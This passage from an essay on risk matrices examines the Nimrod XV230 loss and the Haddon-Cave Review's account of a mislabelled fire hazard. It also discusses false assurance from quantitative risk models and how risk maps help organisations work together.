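On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The first warning came 11 minutes after the aircraft refuelled in mid-air, and the last radio contact was five minutes later, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached a hot-air duct in a compartment beside a fuel tank. The crew could not reach the fire, and the compartment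 had no automatic system to put it out.

The government commissioned the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate why nobody had dealt with the hazard. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that engineers had built the hazard into the aircraft in three stages: they fitted the duct in about 1969, connected a cooling system to it in about 1979, and added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

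The aircraft's safety case was the best chance to notice the danger. It ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to a passage from the review quoted in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of Deviance*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

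The review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes the handling of H73, the fire hazard from the duct. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both. The company gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had finished the job, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the company's reports. The ministry's team then classified the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable".

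That rating depended on a judgement of likelihood. Baber, who led the ministry's team, said that an explosion in the compartment had been rated "improbable" but should have had a higher grade, which would have warranted further action, Army Technology reports. The military Board of Inquiry also listed "overly optimistic hazard/risk categorisation" among the contributing factors, according to FlightGlobal.

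The evidence for "improbable" was poor. Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. By the rule of three, even 30 years without such a fire would be consistent with a fleet-wide rate of up to one every ten years. The permanent refuelling equipment had been in place for only about 16 years when the team finished the safety case, which would raise that limit to one every five years. The fleet also had a history of fuel leaks, and in November 2004, four months before the safety case was completed, the cooling system's duct had ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave said this rupture should have been a "wake up call".

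When a hazard's label changes from "Open" to "Tolerable", readers assume that the remaining work on it is finished. After H73's label changed this way, nothing in the safety case gave anyone a reason to ask why a compartment with fuel pipes and a duct at 400 degrees had no fire suppression. The crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, were the most likely to ask, but they had no part in writing the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed.

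The categories were only partly to blame. The same team could have written "one in a million" on the same evidence and been just as wrong. Haddon-Cave put most of the blame on leadership, budget cuts, careless contractors and a ministry team that did not check their work. But the categories made the error more damaging, because one word determined whether the hazard needed more attention. Haddon-Cave also complained that safety cases in general gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones.

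Records that people create to protect themselves can at least be used to hold them responsible. BAE Systems had marked H73 "Open" and the ministry had later marked it "Tolerable", so Haddon-Cave could trace who had made the decision and when.

Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted to keep them. He recommended that the armed forces write their own, with a major role for front-line maintainers and operators, and rename them "Risk Cases" so that nobody would start by assuming that an aircraft was safe. Each aircraft type would have one short Risk Case, backed by a single risk register. The UK set up a new military aviation regulator in April 2010, and the rules for military aviation still recommend a matrix. After a serious failure of hazard classification, the UK kept the matrix and tried to change who used it and how.

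### Rituals with numbers

Quantitative models can also provide false assurance. In *How I Became a Better Safety Engineer*, Miller (2022) describes an explosion at a plant where he worked, after ten years of using conventional hazard analysis. He came to see the plant's quantitative risk assessment as a root cause. Frame and colleagues called the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac a "compliance exercise". The test reported enough capital in every quarter before the two companies failed.

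Power's argument applies to these methods too. An auditor can more easily check that a simulation completed 10,000 runs than that its loss distribution is right. A complex analysis may also be harder to challenge than a coloured grid. Haddon-Cave describes safety-argument diagrams several yards long and warns of "false comfort in complexity". He cites the safety researcher Tim Kelly, who says that nobody can judge an argument by the number of boxes or colours in its diagram.

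Numbers still have an advantage for frequent events such as the service outage, because the developer can check them against its records, whereas "likely" could fit almost any record. The developer can't check either method's estimate for risk D this way, so whether the assessment becomes a ritual depends mostly on how people use the method.

### Maps that help people work together

A matrix can be useful even when its ratings are unreliable. In *Performing risk and the project* (2013), Silvia Jordan, Lene Jørgensen and Hermann Mitterhofer studied how risk maps were used in a project shared by several organizations. They found that the maps helped participants settle competing interests and build confidence in the project's progress. The maps gave people from different organizations one picture to refer to when they discussed what might go wrong.

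This is good evidence for the defenders' claim about discussion, although it comes from a single project. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the researchers studied how the maps affected relationships, not whether they reduced losses. Confidence is valuable if a project is sound, but Rae and Alexander warn about maps that build confidence in an unsound project without revealing the problem.

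The two cases differ most obviously in who took part. People on the shared project used their maps to deal with one another. On the Nimrod, a contractor did most of the analysis without the people who flew and repaired the aircraft, and handed it over in a slide presentation. But participation is not enough, because a group can agree on a bad rating. The organization also has to assign someone to argue against ratings, and it has to reopen them when new evidence arrives, as the ministry should have done after the duct ruptured in 2004.

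The developer could build these habits into its register by recording, beside risk D's rating, the evidence, the name of someone who disagreed, and the test result or incident that would require a new assessment. It could also leave the likelihood "unrated" until somebody had evidence for it, and treat an unrated catastrophic risk as urgent. The mistake on the Nimrod was to replace H73's accurate entry, "Open", before anyone had done the work.

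A company can test whether its reviews detect errors by planting three false ratings in a copy of its risk register before a review, as Murray and colleagues did with the probabilities they sent to an expert. Reviewers who catch 80% of such errors would miss all three less than 1% of the time, if they judge each entry independently. If the reviewers missed all three, the board would have good reason to distrust the other ratings they had approved.
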